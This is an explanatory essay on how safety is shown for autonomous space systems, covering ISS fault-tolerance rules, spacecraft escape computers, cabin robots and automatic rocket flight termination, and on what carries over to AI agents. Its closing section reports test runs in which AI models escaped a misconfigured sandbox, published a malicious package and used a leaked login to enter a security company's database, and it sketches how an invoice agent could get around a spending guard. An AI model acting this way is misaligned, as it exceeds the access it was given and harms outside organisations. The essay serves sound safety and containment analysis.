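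The station's partner agencies approve these machines themselves, so most of the decisions are internal. But each agency also has to satisfy the others, and in 2019 Roscosmos objected to a spacecraft that NASA had already cleared.

### What NASA accepted without a crew

In April 2005 NASA launched DART, an uncrewed spacecraft meant to approach a satellite without help from the ground. (It is unrelated to the DART probe that struck an asteroid in 2022.) NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes a design that could not tolerate a single fault. DART also couldn't receive commands, which the project considered appropriate for a demonstration of autonomy. It had begun as a low-cost, high-risk experiment. As it became more important to NASA, the agency became less willing to accept failure, but the weaknesses in the design remained.

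One of DART's satellite-navigation receivers misreported the spacecraft's velocity by about 0.6 metres a second. The team had never installed a fix for this known bug and had treated the receiver as perfect in its simulations. The velocity error and a late, poorly tested software change repeatedly threw off DART's estimate of its position. The spacecraft then came within two metres of a checkpoint but missed it, so it didn't start measuring its distance from the satellite accurately.

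DART's collision-avoidance software activated 83 seconds before the impact, but it used the same faulty navigation data. When DART hit the satellite at 1.5 metres a second, its navigation system calculated that the spacecraft was 130 metres away and retreating.

Both spacecraft survived. NASA's investigators recommended that future missions of this kind have collision-avoidance sensors completely independent of the main navigation sensors, and that NASA set a minimum fault tolerance for them. They also found that the team had analysed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not what would happen if it kept working badly, as the receiver did. Any safety rule based on counting failures has this weakness, because it protects only against the kinds of failure that people thought to include.

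### Two failures or one

Fault tolerance is the number of failures a system can suffer and still avoid a given harm. NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019) sets three required levels, depending on how severe the harm would be.

| Severity | Examples of harm | What must not be able to cause it | Controls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Bruises, damage to minor equipment | Normally left to the equipment's provider | No fixed number |
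| Critical | An injury that needs medical help, loss of an uncrewed cargo ship | Any single failure or operator error | Two |
| Catastrophic | A disabling or fatal injury, loss of the station or of a spacecraft built for a crew | Any two failures, two operator errors, or one of each | Three |

Unlike the US rules for destroying a stray rocket, the rule sets no limit on how often a control may fail. This helps when engineers have built only one or two copies of a machine and have no record of its reliability. But it also counts a poor control the same as a good one. Three independent controls that each fail once in 10 demands will all fail together once in 1,000 demands. Two independent controls that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together once in a million, but only the first design has enough controls for a catastrophic hazard.

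NASA counts controls as independent only if no single credible failure, event or environment can eliminate more than one of them. For example, a thruster that could injure a spacewalker might have three switches in series, all of which must be closed for it to fire, so that if two failed, the third would still block it. But if one timer closes all three switches, NASA counts them as a single control, because a fault in the timer could close all three.

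One mistake in a program could remove several hazard controls at once. NASA therefore applies extra requirements when a project uses more than one software control against the same hazard, such as separating the control paths or using fault-tolerant computers. No single command from the crew's computers may cause a hazard. NASA's software rules have also required an operator to take at least two independent actions to override a safety-critical function, which makes an accidental override less likely.

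Some equipment cannot have three layers. A pressure tank has only one wall, so its designers may rely on extra strength and careful inspection instead. For other equipment, NASA's first choice is to remove the hazard by design, followed by automatic safety devices, then alarms, and finally procedures and training. British nuclear inspectors prefer a similar order.

A safety review panel examines each project's hazards and evidence and decides case by case which verification is acceptable. Visiting spacecraft also have their own detailed requirements. The 2019 document came after the dockings described below, but the partners already had common safety requirements in EverySpec's *SSP 50021, Safety Requirements Document* (1995), which applied to every American and international organisation involved in the station.

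An approaching spacecraft is especially hard to make safe. Its thrusters must not push it into the station, but they must work when it needs to brake. A pond robot is safe once a guard cuts its power, whereas a spacecraft without power keeps moving. If it lost power 20 metres from the station while closing at 10 centimetres a second, it would reach the station in a little over three minutes. For most of the approach, the safe state is therefore a course away from the station, and some onboard system must still work to put the spacecraft on it.

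### A separate computer to fly Europe's cargo ship away

The European Space Agency (ESA) built the Automated Transfer Vehicle, or ATV, to carry supplies and dock by itself with the station's Russian Zvezda module. The first one, Jules Verne, flew in 2008. Its main computers controlled the normal approach. If a separate computer, the monitoring and safing unit, detected a critical failure or an unsafe situation, it would isolate the normal systems and command the ship to move away, according to ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008).

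The unit did not need the main computers to carry out this manoeuvre. ESA's *Jules Verne ready to demonstrate critical manoeuvre* describes the unit as completely independent, with thrusters and other systems reserved for its use. It was therefore a guard like the whiskers on the pond robot, but it had to steer a spacecraft instead of just cutting the power.

The unit itself had no backup. Spaceflight Now calls it a "last-chance" computer and reports that ESA tested it when Jules Verne was more than 16,000 kilometres behind the station. Controllers in Toulouse sent a "red button" command, the ship shut down its normal control system, and the unit moved the ship away from an imaginary point in space. On a real approach, ground controllers, the ship's onboard computer or the station's crew could order the same manoeuvre.

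Jules Verne then had to complete two rehearsals near the station before it could dock.

| Date in 2008 | Closest approach | What ESA tested |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | More than 16,000 km | The separate computer takes over and moves the ship away |
| 29 March | About 3.5 km | The ship finds its way by satellite navigation, then escapes on command |
| 31 March | 11 m | The ship controls its position at close range, and the ground and the crew try out their emergency commands |
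| 3 April | Docking | The complete approach |

ESA's *Jules Verne ATV approaches the ISS* (2008) reports that mission managers analysed the data from 29 March with NASA and their Russian partners before going ahead with the second rehearsal. According to *Impressive dress-rehearsal for Jules Verne ATV* (2008), the approach to 11 metres then cleared the way for the docking attempt.

This order let ESA try the ship's escape manoeuvre before anyone's safety depended on it. It also showed that the spacecraft, the station and control centres in three countries could work together. But one successful manoeuvre was very weak evidence of reliability. By the formula for failure-free trials, it shows with 95% confidence only that the manoeuvre works more than 5% of the time. The test on 14 March also began with a command from the ground, so it didn't show that the unit would recognise a failure without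 help. ESA had to rely on its analysis and on tests before launch for that.

### Russia's objection to Crew Dragon

Government Executive's *The NASA Decision Russia Didn't Like* (2019) reports that European, Japanese and other spacecraft visiting the station carried independent systems to steer them away if their main computers failed. Crew Dragon, which the American company SpaceX built to carry astronauts, had no separate computer for this and relied on redundancy within its main computer system. It made its first test flight in March 2019 with nobody on board, but three people were on the station.

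NASA considered this sufficient, but Roscosmos issued a dissenting opinion at a flight readiness review on 22 February, eight days before the planned launch. According to The Space Review, Roscosmos worried that Crew Dragon might crash into the station if its flight computers malfunctioned.

Crew Dragon's direction of approach made such a malfunction more dangerous. It came in from the front and had to accelerate and brake. SpaceX's older cargo Dragon came up from below, and a robotic arm on the station caught it. Hans Koenigsmann, a SpaceX vice president, told SpaceNews that the cargo ship would slowly fall away from the station if it did nothing.

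Redundant computers can cover for one that breaks down, but not for a mistake in software they all run. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a spacecraft needs two of its three main computers. Each breaks down in 1 approach in 1,000, and a shared software mistake disables all three in 1 approach in 10,000.

At least two computers will break down in about 3 approaches in a million. The shared mistake, at 100 in a million, is over 30 times as likely, so a fourth computer running the same program would barely reduce the risk. A separate backup that works 99 times out of 100 would reduce the total risk from about 103 in a million to about 1 in a million, as long as the mistake couldn't disable the backup too.

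A separate backup also has drawbacks. It could take over when nothing is wrong, and ATV's backup replaced the working main computers with a single one. NASA's rule for spacecraft that carry people requires them to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe, but whether the redundant parts should be similar or dissimilar depends on the safety analysis. Neither agency seems to have published the analysis behind its position on Crew Dragon, so it's hard to say which was right.

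Part of the problem was poor communication. Roscosmos had raised the subject in December 2018, but Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran human exploration at NASA, admitted that he had not kept in touch during a 35-day government shutdown. He later told his team to examine more rigorously how the spacecraft would detect and respond to failures. He wanted to be sure it could not go "dead or dormant" and keep drifting towards the station.

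On 27 February the two agencies agreed on how to conduct the approach. The crew would close hatches inside the station and be ready to enter the docked Soyuz, which could take them home. SpaceNews also describes a test in which the crew would order Crew Dragon to retreat from 150 to 180 metres, and a further stop at 20 metres before docking. Sergei Krikalyov of Roscosmos adds in TASS's *Safest trajectory selected for Crew Dragon to dock with orbital outpost* that the chosen trajectory posed the least threat in a malfunction.

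These precautions mainly protected the crew from the consequences of a collision. Roscosmos had worried that Crew Dragon lacked a separate computer, and the precautions did not add one. A crash could still have damaged the station beyond repair. Crew Dragon docked safely on 3 March, but NASA already considered a failure very unlikely, so one success provided very little evidence about the risk.

The crew's ability to order a retreat mattered that August, when an uncrewed Soyuz could not complete its automatic docking and cosmonauts on the station aborted the attempt. Early data placed the fault on the station, not the Soyuz, according to NASA's *Russian Spacecraft Docking Attempt No Earlier Than Monday*, so a second computer on the spacecraft would not have prevented it.

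### Robonaut 2 and the force of an arm

Robots inside the cabin can injure the people next to them, though they don't threaten to destroy the station. Robonaut 2, a humanoid torso with two arms that NASA developed with General Motors, first moved on the station in October 2011. *Robonaut's Return to ISS* (Rogers, 2019) describes it as the first robot to work inside a spacecraft without a cage around it.

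Controllers on the ground usually operated Robonaut 2. It made a few small decisions itself. For example, it used its cameras to check whether it had flipped a switch, and tried again if it hadn't. Ahlstrom, Diftler and colleagues report in *Robonaut 2 on the International Space Station* that the team ran six checkouts before any larger movements. Free movement began only when NASA's safety staff were satisfied that the robot's safety systems worked.

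Those systems were so cautious that they interfered with the work. Rogers, the project's deputy manager, reports frequent false alarms and says that the safety checks pushed the processors to their limit. Each change, such as relaxing a force limit, needed approval from the safety review panel. Rogers still calls this caution the right approach for a first robot.

In 2014 an astronaut fitted the robot with legs for climbing around the cabin, and it received a new safety system. NASA's *ISS Mobility Upgrade* reports that the protection against excessive force could tolerate two faults, and the protection against the feet accidentally letting go could tolerate one. This matches the station's rule if excessive force could disable or kill someone and a lost grip would do less harm.

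The system limited three kinds of force: a steady push, a blow from a moving limb, and crushing. For blows, the team replaced a speed limit with a limit on momentum, which is mass times speed. Suppose an arm behaves like a 10-kilogram mass when it swings from the shoulder and like a 2-kilogram mass when only the hand moves. A single speed limit has to be low enough for the whole arm, perhaps 0.2 metres a second, which gives the arm a momentum of 2 kilogram-metres a second. A limit set at that momentum would let the hand alone move at up to 1 metre a second.

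The new limit lets the robot move faster without increasing its momentum, but a blow from the hand would carry more energy than one from the arm. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so the hand would carry 1 joule and the arm only 0.2. Engineers would also need to show that a small, fast hand could not do more damage than a slow arm, for example by striking an eye.

Two computers checked the movements of the legs. One controlled the legs, and the other repeated the calculations using the same data, received through a separate channel. The designers left out brakes, partly so that astronauts could push the robot aside in an emergency. Brakes that lock without power, like those on the Fukushima arm, would be a hazard in a narrow escape route. The updated software also paused the robot before cutting its motor power, so that a brief false alarm would not have to end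 the session.

Even so, Robonaut 2 did not fully meet the rules. A delay to its battery pack led to a non-compliance report about the excessive-force controls. Such reports are the station's procedure for equipment that misses a safety requirement, and they let managers accept extra risk. The team closed this report during later repairs.

Those repairs followed an electrical fault. Soon after the upgrade, the robot's processors stopped responding and eventually would not start. Astronauts spent ten sessions looking for the cause before NASA returned the robot to Earth in 2018. Engineers found that a return wire for the computers' power was missing, so the current had taken a path too small for it and a connector had overheated. The wire had been missing all along, but the original processors used too little power to reveal the problem. Years of safe operation with the old processors were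 therefore little evidence that the wiring could handle the new ones.

### Astrobee and a planner that learned from examples

Astrobee is much easier to make safe. It is a 30-centimetre cube that moves through the cabin using jets of cabin air. Operators can set keep-out zones, and the crew can stop it. Its small size and low speed also limit the harm from a mistake. At roughly 10 kilograms and 0.2 metres a second, it would have about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, similar to that of an apple dropped from 20 centimetres when it lands.

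On 13 February 2025, researchers used Astrobee for the first test of machine-learning-based control on the station. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, describe a neural network that suggests a path and a conventional program, the optimiser, that corrects it. The optimiser looks for the path that needs the least control effort while obeying limits on speed, turning rate, thrust and distance from obstacles. It works in a loop:

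1. It starts from a guess, normally a straight line to the goal.
2. It replaces the difficult problem with a simpler one that is accurate close to the guess.
3. It solves the simpler problem, with penalties for breaking a limit or moving too far from the guess.
4. If the simpler problem was accurate enough, the answer becomes the next guess. Otherwise, the program rejects the answer and tries again with adjusted settings.
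5. It stops when it has a good enough path, or reports failure if it cannot find one.

The network replaces only the straight line in the first step. It takes 20 numbers describing the start, the goal and an obstacle, and returns 76 numbers that define a complete path, with four for each of the 19 quantities that describe the robot's motion and thrust. The team trained it on about 13,000 paths that the optimiser had computed in simulation. Most were for the station's Japanese module, and the rest for a flat granite table in California where the team tested the real robot before the flight.

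The session on the station took four hours and covered 18 trajectories. Astrobee flew each task twice, once with the solver starting from the straight-line guess and once with it starting from the learned guess. The table gives the average number of solver steps and the computing time.

| Task | Straight-line guess | Learned guess |
|---|---|---|
| Move without turning | 2,096 steps, 8.3 seconds | 2,357 steps, 8.9 seconds |
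| Move and turn | 634 steps, 2.6 seconds | 254 steps, 1.1 seconds |
| Avoid an obstacle like those in training | 4,182 steps, 14.3 seconds | 2,106 steps, 7.0 seconds |
| Avoid an unfamiliar obstacle | 2,855 steps, 11.2 seconds | 3,065 steps, 12.7 seconds |

The network cut the number of steps by 60% when the robot had to turn and by 50% when it met a familiar kind of obstacle. It did not help with simple movements, where a straight line is already a good guess, or with unfamiliar obstacles. For most unfamiliar obstacles, the network produced an impossible path, such as one through the obstacle, and the optimiser had to repair it.

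That failure is useful evidence about the design because the network went wrong on problems unlike its training data, as people worry it will, and the main effect was extra computing time. AutoNav's clearance check gives similar protection when learned rules determine which paths a Mars rover should consider first. However, the obstacles in the Astrobee test existed only in software, so the robot could not have hit them even on a bad path.

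The network may also have influenced which path the robot took. Banerjee and colleagues write that both guesses led to the same final path, and their figures support this for tasks without obstacles. But with familiar obstacles, the learned guess led to paths that needed about 32% less control effort, and with unfamiliar ones, about 12% more. The optimiser probably found different ways around the same obstacle, depending on which guess it started from. Both paths should have obeyed the limits, but the difference in effort would matter on a mission short of power.

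The optimiser can enforce only the limits it has been given, and it relies on the robot's own estimate of its position. Astrobee estimates its position by matching camera images to a map, and it drifted off course where the module had few visual features, even when the planned path was sound. The team chose areas with more features, reduced turning, and added a way to abort so that operators on the ground could take over. A planner could also run out of time because other software on the same processor slowed it down, so the team adjusted the limits on its calculations so that it would finish reliably.

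Banerjee and colleagues suggest that future software could recognise unfamiliar problems and go back to the straight-line guess, which would avoid wasting computing time. A robot that has lost its position would still need a separate way to stop.

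## Automatic flight termination on rockets

A robot in a space station's cabin can usually stop when something goes wrong, but a large rocket that veers off course after launch cannot, and it may be carrying hundreds of tonnes of propellant towards a town. Large rockets therefore carry a flight termination system, which usually tears the rocket open with explosives. For decades a person on the ground decided when to use it, but in 2017 a rocket flew from Florida with an onboard computer making that decision alone.

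The flight termination computer is separate from the guidance computer that steers the rocket, and it decides only whether to end the flight. It isn't a robot in the everyday sense, but it makes that decision without human approval. US launch rules require the overall termination system to have 99.9% reliability, at 95% confidence.

### An officer with a transmitter

Under the older federal rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a flight safety official starts the termination and a ground station transmits the command to the rocket. To prevent a stray signal from setting off the explosives, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) requires the rocket to receive a valid "arm" command before it will accept a "terminate" command. This standard, also known as RCC 319, covers the main American military test ranges and NASA's launch sites.

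The space shuttle's two boosters carried a system of this kind. *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* lists two antennas, two receivers and two detonators for each booster, but only one device for arming the explosives. The charges would cut the motor case open along 70% of its length.

A NASA official told the journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan that a person takes three to five seconds to decide whether to terminate a flight, whereas an onboard computer takes milliseconds. A rocket moving at 2 kilometres a second travels 6 to 10 kilometres while a person decides. Most ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second between the command and the system acting, which adds up to half a kilometre.

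A slow termination system has to act while the rocket is still far from anyone, so it may end flights that could have recovered and reached a useful orbit. The ground equipment can also lose sight of a rocket beyond the horizon, and crews often needed 72 hours to set it up for a different launch.

### How the onboard computer decides

An automatic system follows rules that engineers set before the flight:

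1. Engineers load a file containing the limits for that mission, such as the boundaries the rocket must not cross.
2. During the flight, at least two independent sources track the rocket. One might use satellite navigation and the other might measure the rocket's own acceleration and rotation.
3. The computer checks that the data are valid and compares them with the limits.
4. If the rocket breaks a limit, flies erratically or starts to break up, the computer fires the explosives.
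5. The system can disarm itself only after at least two different measures, such as altitude and time of flight, show that the stage has reached orbit or can no longer reach a protected area.

The federal rule in eCFR's *Safety criteria* also requires the system to end the flight if it loses valid tracking data and the rocket might go on to break a limit. The Range Commanders Council allows tracking gaps of up to three seconds. A rocket that is on course can therefore be destroyed because the computer can't determine the rocket's position.

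NASA's DART spacecraft lacked this kind of independent tracking when it hit a satellite. If a rocket's termination system shares a motion sensor with its guidance system, the computer must check that sensor against another source after every critical event in the flight. If the two sources disagree, the computer still may not be able to tell which is wrong. Under the standard, the weight given to any further sources is decided case by case.

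Destroying a rocket is not always the safest choice, because the debris can fall on people. In 2011, officials in California destroyed a Minuteman missile that was flying east over land instead of west over the ocean. Burton Catledge, an Air Force officer there, recalls that they could not confirm whether anyone was in the area where the debris fell. No one was hurt. Federal rules require operators to set limits that avoid destroying a rocket when doing so would endanger the public more than letting it fly on. With an automatic system, engineers have to work out these trade-offs before launch.

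### One vote or two

The standard does not allow any single failure to disable the termination system, so in an automatic system with two computers, either one must be able to destroy the rocket by itself. The proposed pond robot used the same one-out-of-two vote for its obstacle sensors. In both cases, this arrangement causes more false alarms.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each computer fails to destroy 1 in 100 rockets that it should, and wrongly destroys 1 in 1,000 good ones. If the computers' errors are independent, the choice of voting rule has these effects.

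| Who must vote to destroy | Dangerous rockets missed, per million | Good rockets destroyed, per million |
|---|---|---|
| One computer alone | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 100 | 1,999 |
| Both of two | 19,900 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 298 | 3 |

When a rocket has no crew, failing to destroy it when necessary endangers the public, while destroying it by mistake mostly means that the owner loses a rocket. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that systems for uncrewed rockets are generally designed to destroy the vehicle rather than fail silently, and that many unrecoverable software errors will destroy it. Power failures can have the same effect. If a computer can survive a power cut of only one millisecond, a protective circuit has to trigger the explosives after half a millisecond, while they still work.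 The rocket's owner must formally accept the risk of losing a good rocket in this way.

A wrong decision to destroy a rocket is more serious when astronauts are on board, because it could kill them. NASA generally requires that no single fault can destroy a crewed vehicle, and that designers consider delaying the explosion so that the crew can escape. Even software with a long record on cargo rockets therefore needs a new assessment before it flies with people.

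### What triggers the 99.9% requirement

Commercial launches need an FAA licence, so this is a formal regulatory requirement, unlike most approvals of space robots. The current rules, Part 450, apply in full to every launch licence from 10 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*.

The reliability an operator must show depends on how much harm a failure could do. The FAA measures that harm in conditional expected casualties, the average number of people who would be killed or seriously injured if the failure happened. For example, a failure with a 1 in 50 chance of seriously injuring one person, and no chance of hurting anyone else, has a value of 0.02. The table shows the requirements for the worst reasonably foreseeable failure, counting only people outside the areas the operator controls.

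| Conditional expected casualties | Termination system | Reliability at 95% confidence | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.01 | Highly reliable | 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | Less demanding | 90%, in draft guidance | 29 |
| 0.001 or less | Not required for this purpose | None | None |

The top figure comes from section 450.145, which in August 2026 still required "a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence". The 90% figure has less legal force because it comes from the FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft that describes one acceptable way to meet the rule for the middle band.

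An operator can avoid the requirement by showing that the rocket doesn't have enough energy to leave an area cleared of people. This resembles the glovebox case, where the arm is too weak to break the wall. For failures that could cause many casualties, the operator can also ask the FAA to accept the rocket's demonstrated reliability.

The trigger does not depend on how likely the failure is. Suppose the failure expected to cause 0.02 casualties happens once in 100 flights. Without a termination system, it would add 0.0002 expected casualties to each launch, twice the FAA's limit of 0.0001 for the public's total risk. If falling debris did no harm, a system that worked 90% of the time would cut this to 0.00002, well within the limit. The operator would still need the 99.9% reliable system because of the casualties expected if the failure did happen.

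The requirement also predates automatic termination on operational flights. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) already required a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, when officers still sent the command. The current rule applies this figure separately to the equipment on the rocket and to any equipment off it. If a radio-controlled system just met both targets and needed both parts to work, it would be about 99.8% reliable and would fail about twice as often as either part. An onboard computer removes one of these sources of failure because it doesn't need the ground transmitter.

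### Why nobody destroys 2,995 rockets

Each of the 2,995 trials needed to show 99.9% reliability would have to be an attempt to destroy a rocket in flight. In 2023 SpaceX was launching once or twice a week. At 100 launches a year, the trials would take 30 years, even if the company deliberately blew up every rocket. If the company waited for dangerous failures, and these happened on 1 flight in 100, the trials would take about 3,000 years.

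The rule avoids this problem by requiring *design* reliability, which engineers predict from the design, analysis and tests of the parts. The Range Commanders Council's standard goes further, stating that the 99.9% requirement "will be considered met through compliance with this document", which sets out design rules, component tests and a test of the whole system before flight. The figure therefore indicates how demanding those rules are meant to be, not how often termination systems have worked.

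The component tests are severe. An electronic part for a single flight typically goes through ten temperature cycles to expose early faults, then eight more between −24°C and 61°C. Sample parts that will never fly go through 24 cycles between −34°C and 71°C. For a new rocket, engineers add 11°C to the temperatures they expect until they have data from three representative flights.

Redundancy, like other independent layers of defence, reduces the number of trials needed. If either of two independent chains of equipment can destroy the rocket, the pair is at least 99.9% reliable when each chain fails no more than 3.16% of the time. Engineers can show this with 94 failure-free ground trials of a single chain. To support the assumption of independence, the standard calls for separate batteries and cables, and for mounting the chains as far apart as possible, such as on opposite sides of the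 rocket. But a mistake in the mission file that disabled both computers on 1 flight in 1,000 would by itself use up the 0.1% failure rate allowed.

### How reviewers check the software

Redundancy doesn't protect against mistakes in shared software, so the software needs a different kind of evidence. An independent team must verify it before a range approves the system, and again after every change. The software may not contain undocumented features. Its developers must account for hardware faults that corrupt it, such as a single altered bit in memory, a flood of random data, or a drop in voltage that leaves the processor in an unknown state. FAA rules separately require testing by people outside the development organisation.

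The small scope of the decision makes this review manageable. The computer doesn't weigh competing goals or learn during the flight. Reviewers can examine each rule, and testers can run the computer through thousands of simulated flights, including failures that would be too dangerous to stage. The Range Commanders Council requires automatic systems to accept simulated tracking data in their final flight configuration, so testers can test the actual unit that will fly.

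None of this produces a reliability figure for the decision whether to destroy a rocket. The FAA's draft guidance for less demanding systems defines reliability to include destroying a rocket when necessary and leaving a good one alone, but it doesn't cover the software. The reliability figure applies mostly to the equipment, while the rules for when to fire are checked by inspection, independent tests and simulation. American practice is therefore closer than it first appears to that of the British sandbox, which refused to put a number on an AI component.

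### Flying in the shadow of the human system

An automatic unit can also fly in shadow mode, in which it receives real tracking data and records what it would have done, but people keep control of the explosives. Engineers then compare its decisions with the safety officer's. The Range Commanders Council's standard is compatible with this, because it allows an automatic system to supplement the radio command system. An automatic system may replace the command system only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range.

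Shadow flights are much better at revealing false alarms than missed failures. If a unit flies on 299 normal launches and never calls for destruction, this shows with 95% confidence that it would wrongly destroy fewer than 1% of good rockets. But if another six launches go dangerously wrong and the unit responds correctly each time, this shows with the same confidence only that it detects more than 61% of such failures. Engineers have to use simulations and recordings of past accidents to test how it responds to other failures.

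The first flight without a person ready to press the button was a Falcon 9 launch from Cape Canaveral in 2017. Wayne Monteith, who commanded the Air Force unit there and approved the change, told O'Callaghan that the data had made him confident but that the launch was still "very tense". It went smoothly. Besides speeding up decisions, the automatic system soon let rockets fly south from Florida on routes that the ground stations covered poorly, and Catledge doubts that SpaceX could have launched so often without it.

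NASA developed software that other organisations can reuse. Its core program, the Core Autonomous Safety Software, applies the rules. A wrapper connects the core to a particular rocket's hardware, and the mission file supplies the limits for one flight. NASA tested its own termination unit on a Rocket Lab Electron rocket in January 2023. In 2024 NASA said that the only automatic system the US Space Force had approved by then was built around this core.

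Several rockets use the same core program, so each flight adds some evidence about it, but a hidden mistake in it could affect all of them. A good record for the core is little evidence that the wrapper on a new rocket works, or that someone has entered the right boundaries for the next mission.

### Late and mistaken terminations

People have made errors in both directions, and an automatic system has now had a serious failure too. O'Callaghan's account includes these three cases.

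| Rocket | Who or what decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Long March 3B, 1996 | People, who chose not to destroy it | It crashed near a village. China reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds |
| Electron, 2017 | A safety officer, who had lost contact with the rocket | The officer ended the flight. Rocket Lab later traced the lost contact to a programming error in ground equipment |
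| Starship, 2023 | An onboard computer | The detonators fired, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds |

According to Wayne Eleazer, a retired Air Force officer, China held back from destroying a rocket in 1996 for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. A computer would apply its preset limits without hesitation, though the people who set them might take the same buildings into account. The Electron error came from a broken link between the rocket and the ground. An onboard computer would not have needed that link, but it could make a similar mistake if it lost its own tracking data.

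Starship's first full flight, in April 2023, is the most informative case. Space Explored, citing SpaceX's account, reports that fires from a propellant leak cut the connection between the engines and the flight computer, so the rocket could no longer steer. It began to tumble. SpaceX states that its automatic system then issued the destruct command and that all the detonators fired as expected. The rocket should have broken up almost at once, but it kept tumbling. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, thought the thicker air at lower altitude had probably helped to destroy it.

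On this evidence, the computer's decision to destroy the rocket was sound, but the explosives were inadequate. Musk said the system had taken "way too long to rupture the tanks" and needed a much longer explosive cord. Charlie Garcia, an engineer at another company who studied the video, similarly suggested that Starship, the most powerful rocket ever to lift off, needed a stronger charge to break it. However, SpaceX had not published a full account of the failure, so outsiders could not check exactly when the computer gave the command or whether every charge worked as designed.

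Redundancy would not have helped, because a second set of detonators would have set off charges that were just as weak. Testing each detonator separately would not have revealed the problem either. Engineers had to show that the explosion would break open this particular rocket. If the system had been 99.9% reliable at doing so, it would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing the first time Starship needed it. A mistaken assumption about the strength of the tanks is a much more likely explanation.

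The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico and hurt nobody, but the same failure soon after lift-off could have put thousands of spectators at risk. The FAA required 63 corrective actions before the next flight, including a fix for the termination system. SpaceX began installing a new termination system in September 2023.

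## Which kinds of evidence carry over to AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, for example by running code or sending messages. Evidence from nuclear sites and spacecraft carries over fairly well when it concerns controls outside the agent, such as a spending limit the agent cannot change, but much less well when it concerns how the agent itself will behave. An agent may make thousands of decisions a day by rules that nobody can read, whereas a flight termination computer only decides whether to end a flight, and reviewers can read its rules line by line.

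The cases in the table differ in standing, from binding decisions to proposals that nobody has put into practice.

| Evidence | Case | What makes it work | Does an AI agent meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard | Whiskers that cut a pond robot's power (academic proposal) | The controller cannot alter the guard, and stopping is safe | Yes, if the harm has to pass through the guard |
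| Containment sized for the worst action | Walls stronger than a glovebox arm (sandbox finding) | Engineers can calculate the worst action | Only if it can take few kinds of action |
| Operating limits | At most 3 grams of Fukushima debris at a time (formal approval) | The limit applies to something people can measure | Yes for money, no for "act sensibly" |
| Frozen model | AI that inspects welds (sandbox proposal) | The same model keeps getting the same kind of input | Partly, because its instructions, tools and notes also change |
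| Test statistics | 99.9% reliability for destroying stray rockets (formal rule) | Tests of unchanging parts resemble real use | Rarely |
| Formal proof | Safe-ROS, a robot with a one-rule safety program (academic prototype) | The program is small and its requirement exact | The guard does, but the model does not |
| Human supervision | Engineers who checked Claude's routes on Mars (internal approval) | People have the time and information to find mistakes | Only if its actions are few and can wait |
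| Staged use | Rehearsals before a cargo ship docked (internal approval) | Early failures do little harm, and each stage resembles the next | Yes, until a stage adds a new kind of action |

Four differences between these robots and AI agents account for most of the doubtful answers. An AI agent can take many kinds of action, its mistakes can look like good work, copies of it tend to make the same mistakes, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test.

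### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an agent read the invoices that suppliers send by email and pay them. A separate conventional program, the guard, holds the only login to the bank account. The agent sends the guard a request to pay x pounds. If the guard has already paid T pounds that day, it makes the payment only if

T + x ≤ 500.

The guard caps direct losses at £500 a day without checking whether invoices are genuine. The cap is the same for a forged invoice, a misread decimal point or a deliberate attempt to empty the account, so the company can set it without knowing how the model makes decisions. Similarly, the 3-gram limit at Fukushima applies whichever piece of debris the arm picks up.

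The details of the guard still matter. If the company checks its accounts once a month, the loss could reach £15,500 before anyone notices. If the count restarts at midnight, the agent could spend £500 at 11.59 p.m. and another £500 two minutes later. Two £300 requests that arrive together might both pass if the guard checks each against a total of zero before recording either. As with Remote Agent's deadlock, the remedy is to make the check and the update a single step that nothing can interrupt.

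Stopping is safer for this agent than for a spacecraft about to dock, but if the agent stops after making a payment and before recording it, it may pay the same invoice again when it restarts. The guard should therefore keep its own list of paid invoices.

The cap limits only the money that passes through the guard. Invoices contain names, prices and bank details, and an agent that can send email could send all of them to a stranger without spending anything. It could also tell the finance manager that a supplier has changed banks and is owed £40,000. If the manager believes this and pays by hand, the money bypasses the guard. This could happen even if no one designed the agent to deceive, since it might only be repeating a claim from a forged email.

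Each of these harms needs its own protection. The company could let the agent send email only to approved addresses, and require staff to confirm new bank details by phoning a number already on file. But each tool the agent can use adds more harms to the list. Engineers could work out the greatest pressure a glovebox arm might exert with each tool in the box, but nobody can make a similar list for an agent that can write any program and contact any website.

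If an operator claims that an AI system cannot affect safety functions, Adelard expects a tangible argument to support the claim. To make that argument for the invoice agent, the company would have to identify every way the agent could affect the company's money, data or staff.

### When the boundary is open

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during tests that required them to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

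The cases involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a login leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

These conditions were harsher than ordinary office work, because the testers had asked the models to attack something and had switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The account is also mostly Anthropic's assessment of its own models, though Anthropic had arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

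Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The incidents therefore support using containment, but they also show that a plan to isolate an environment is not evidence that it is isolated. A conventional program could check the boundary before each run by trying to reach outside addresses, and cancel the run if any connection succeeded. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a run if the model unexpectedly reaches the internet or probes the boundary.

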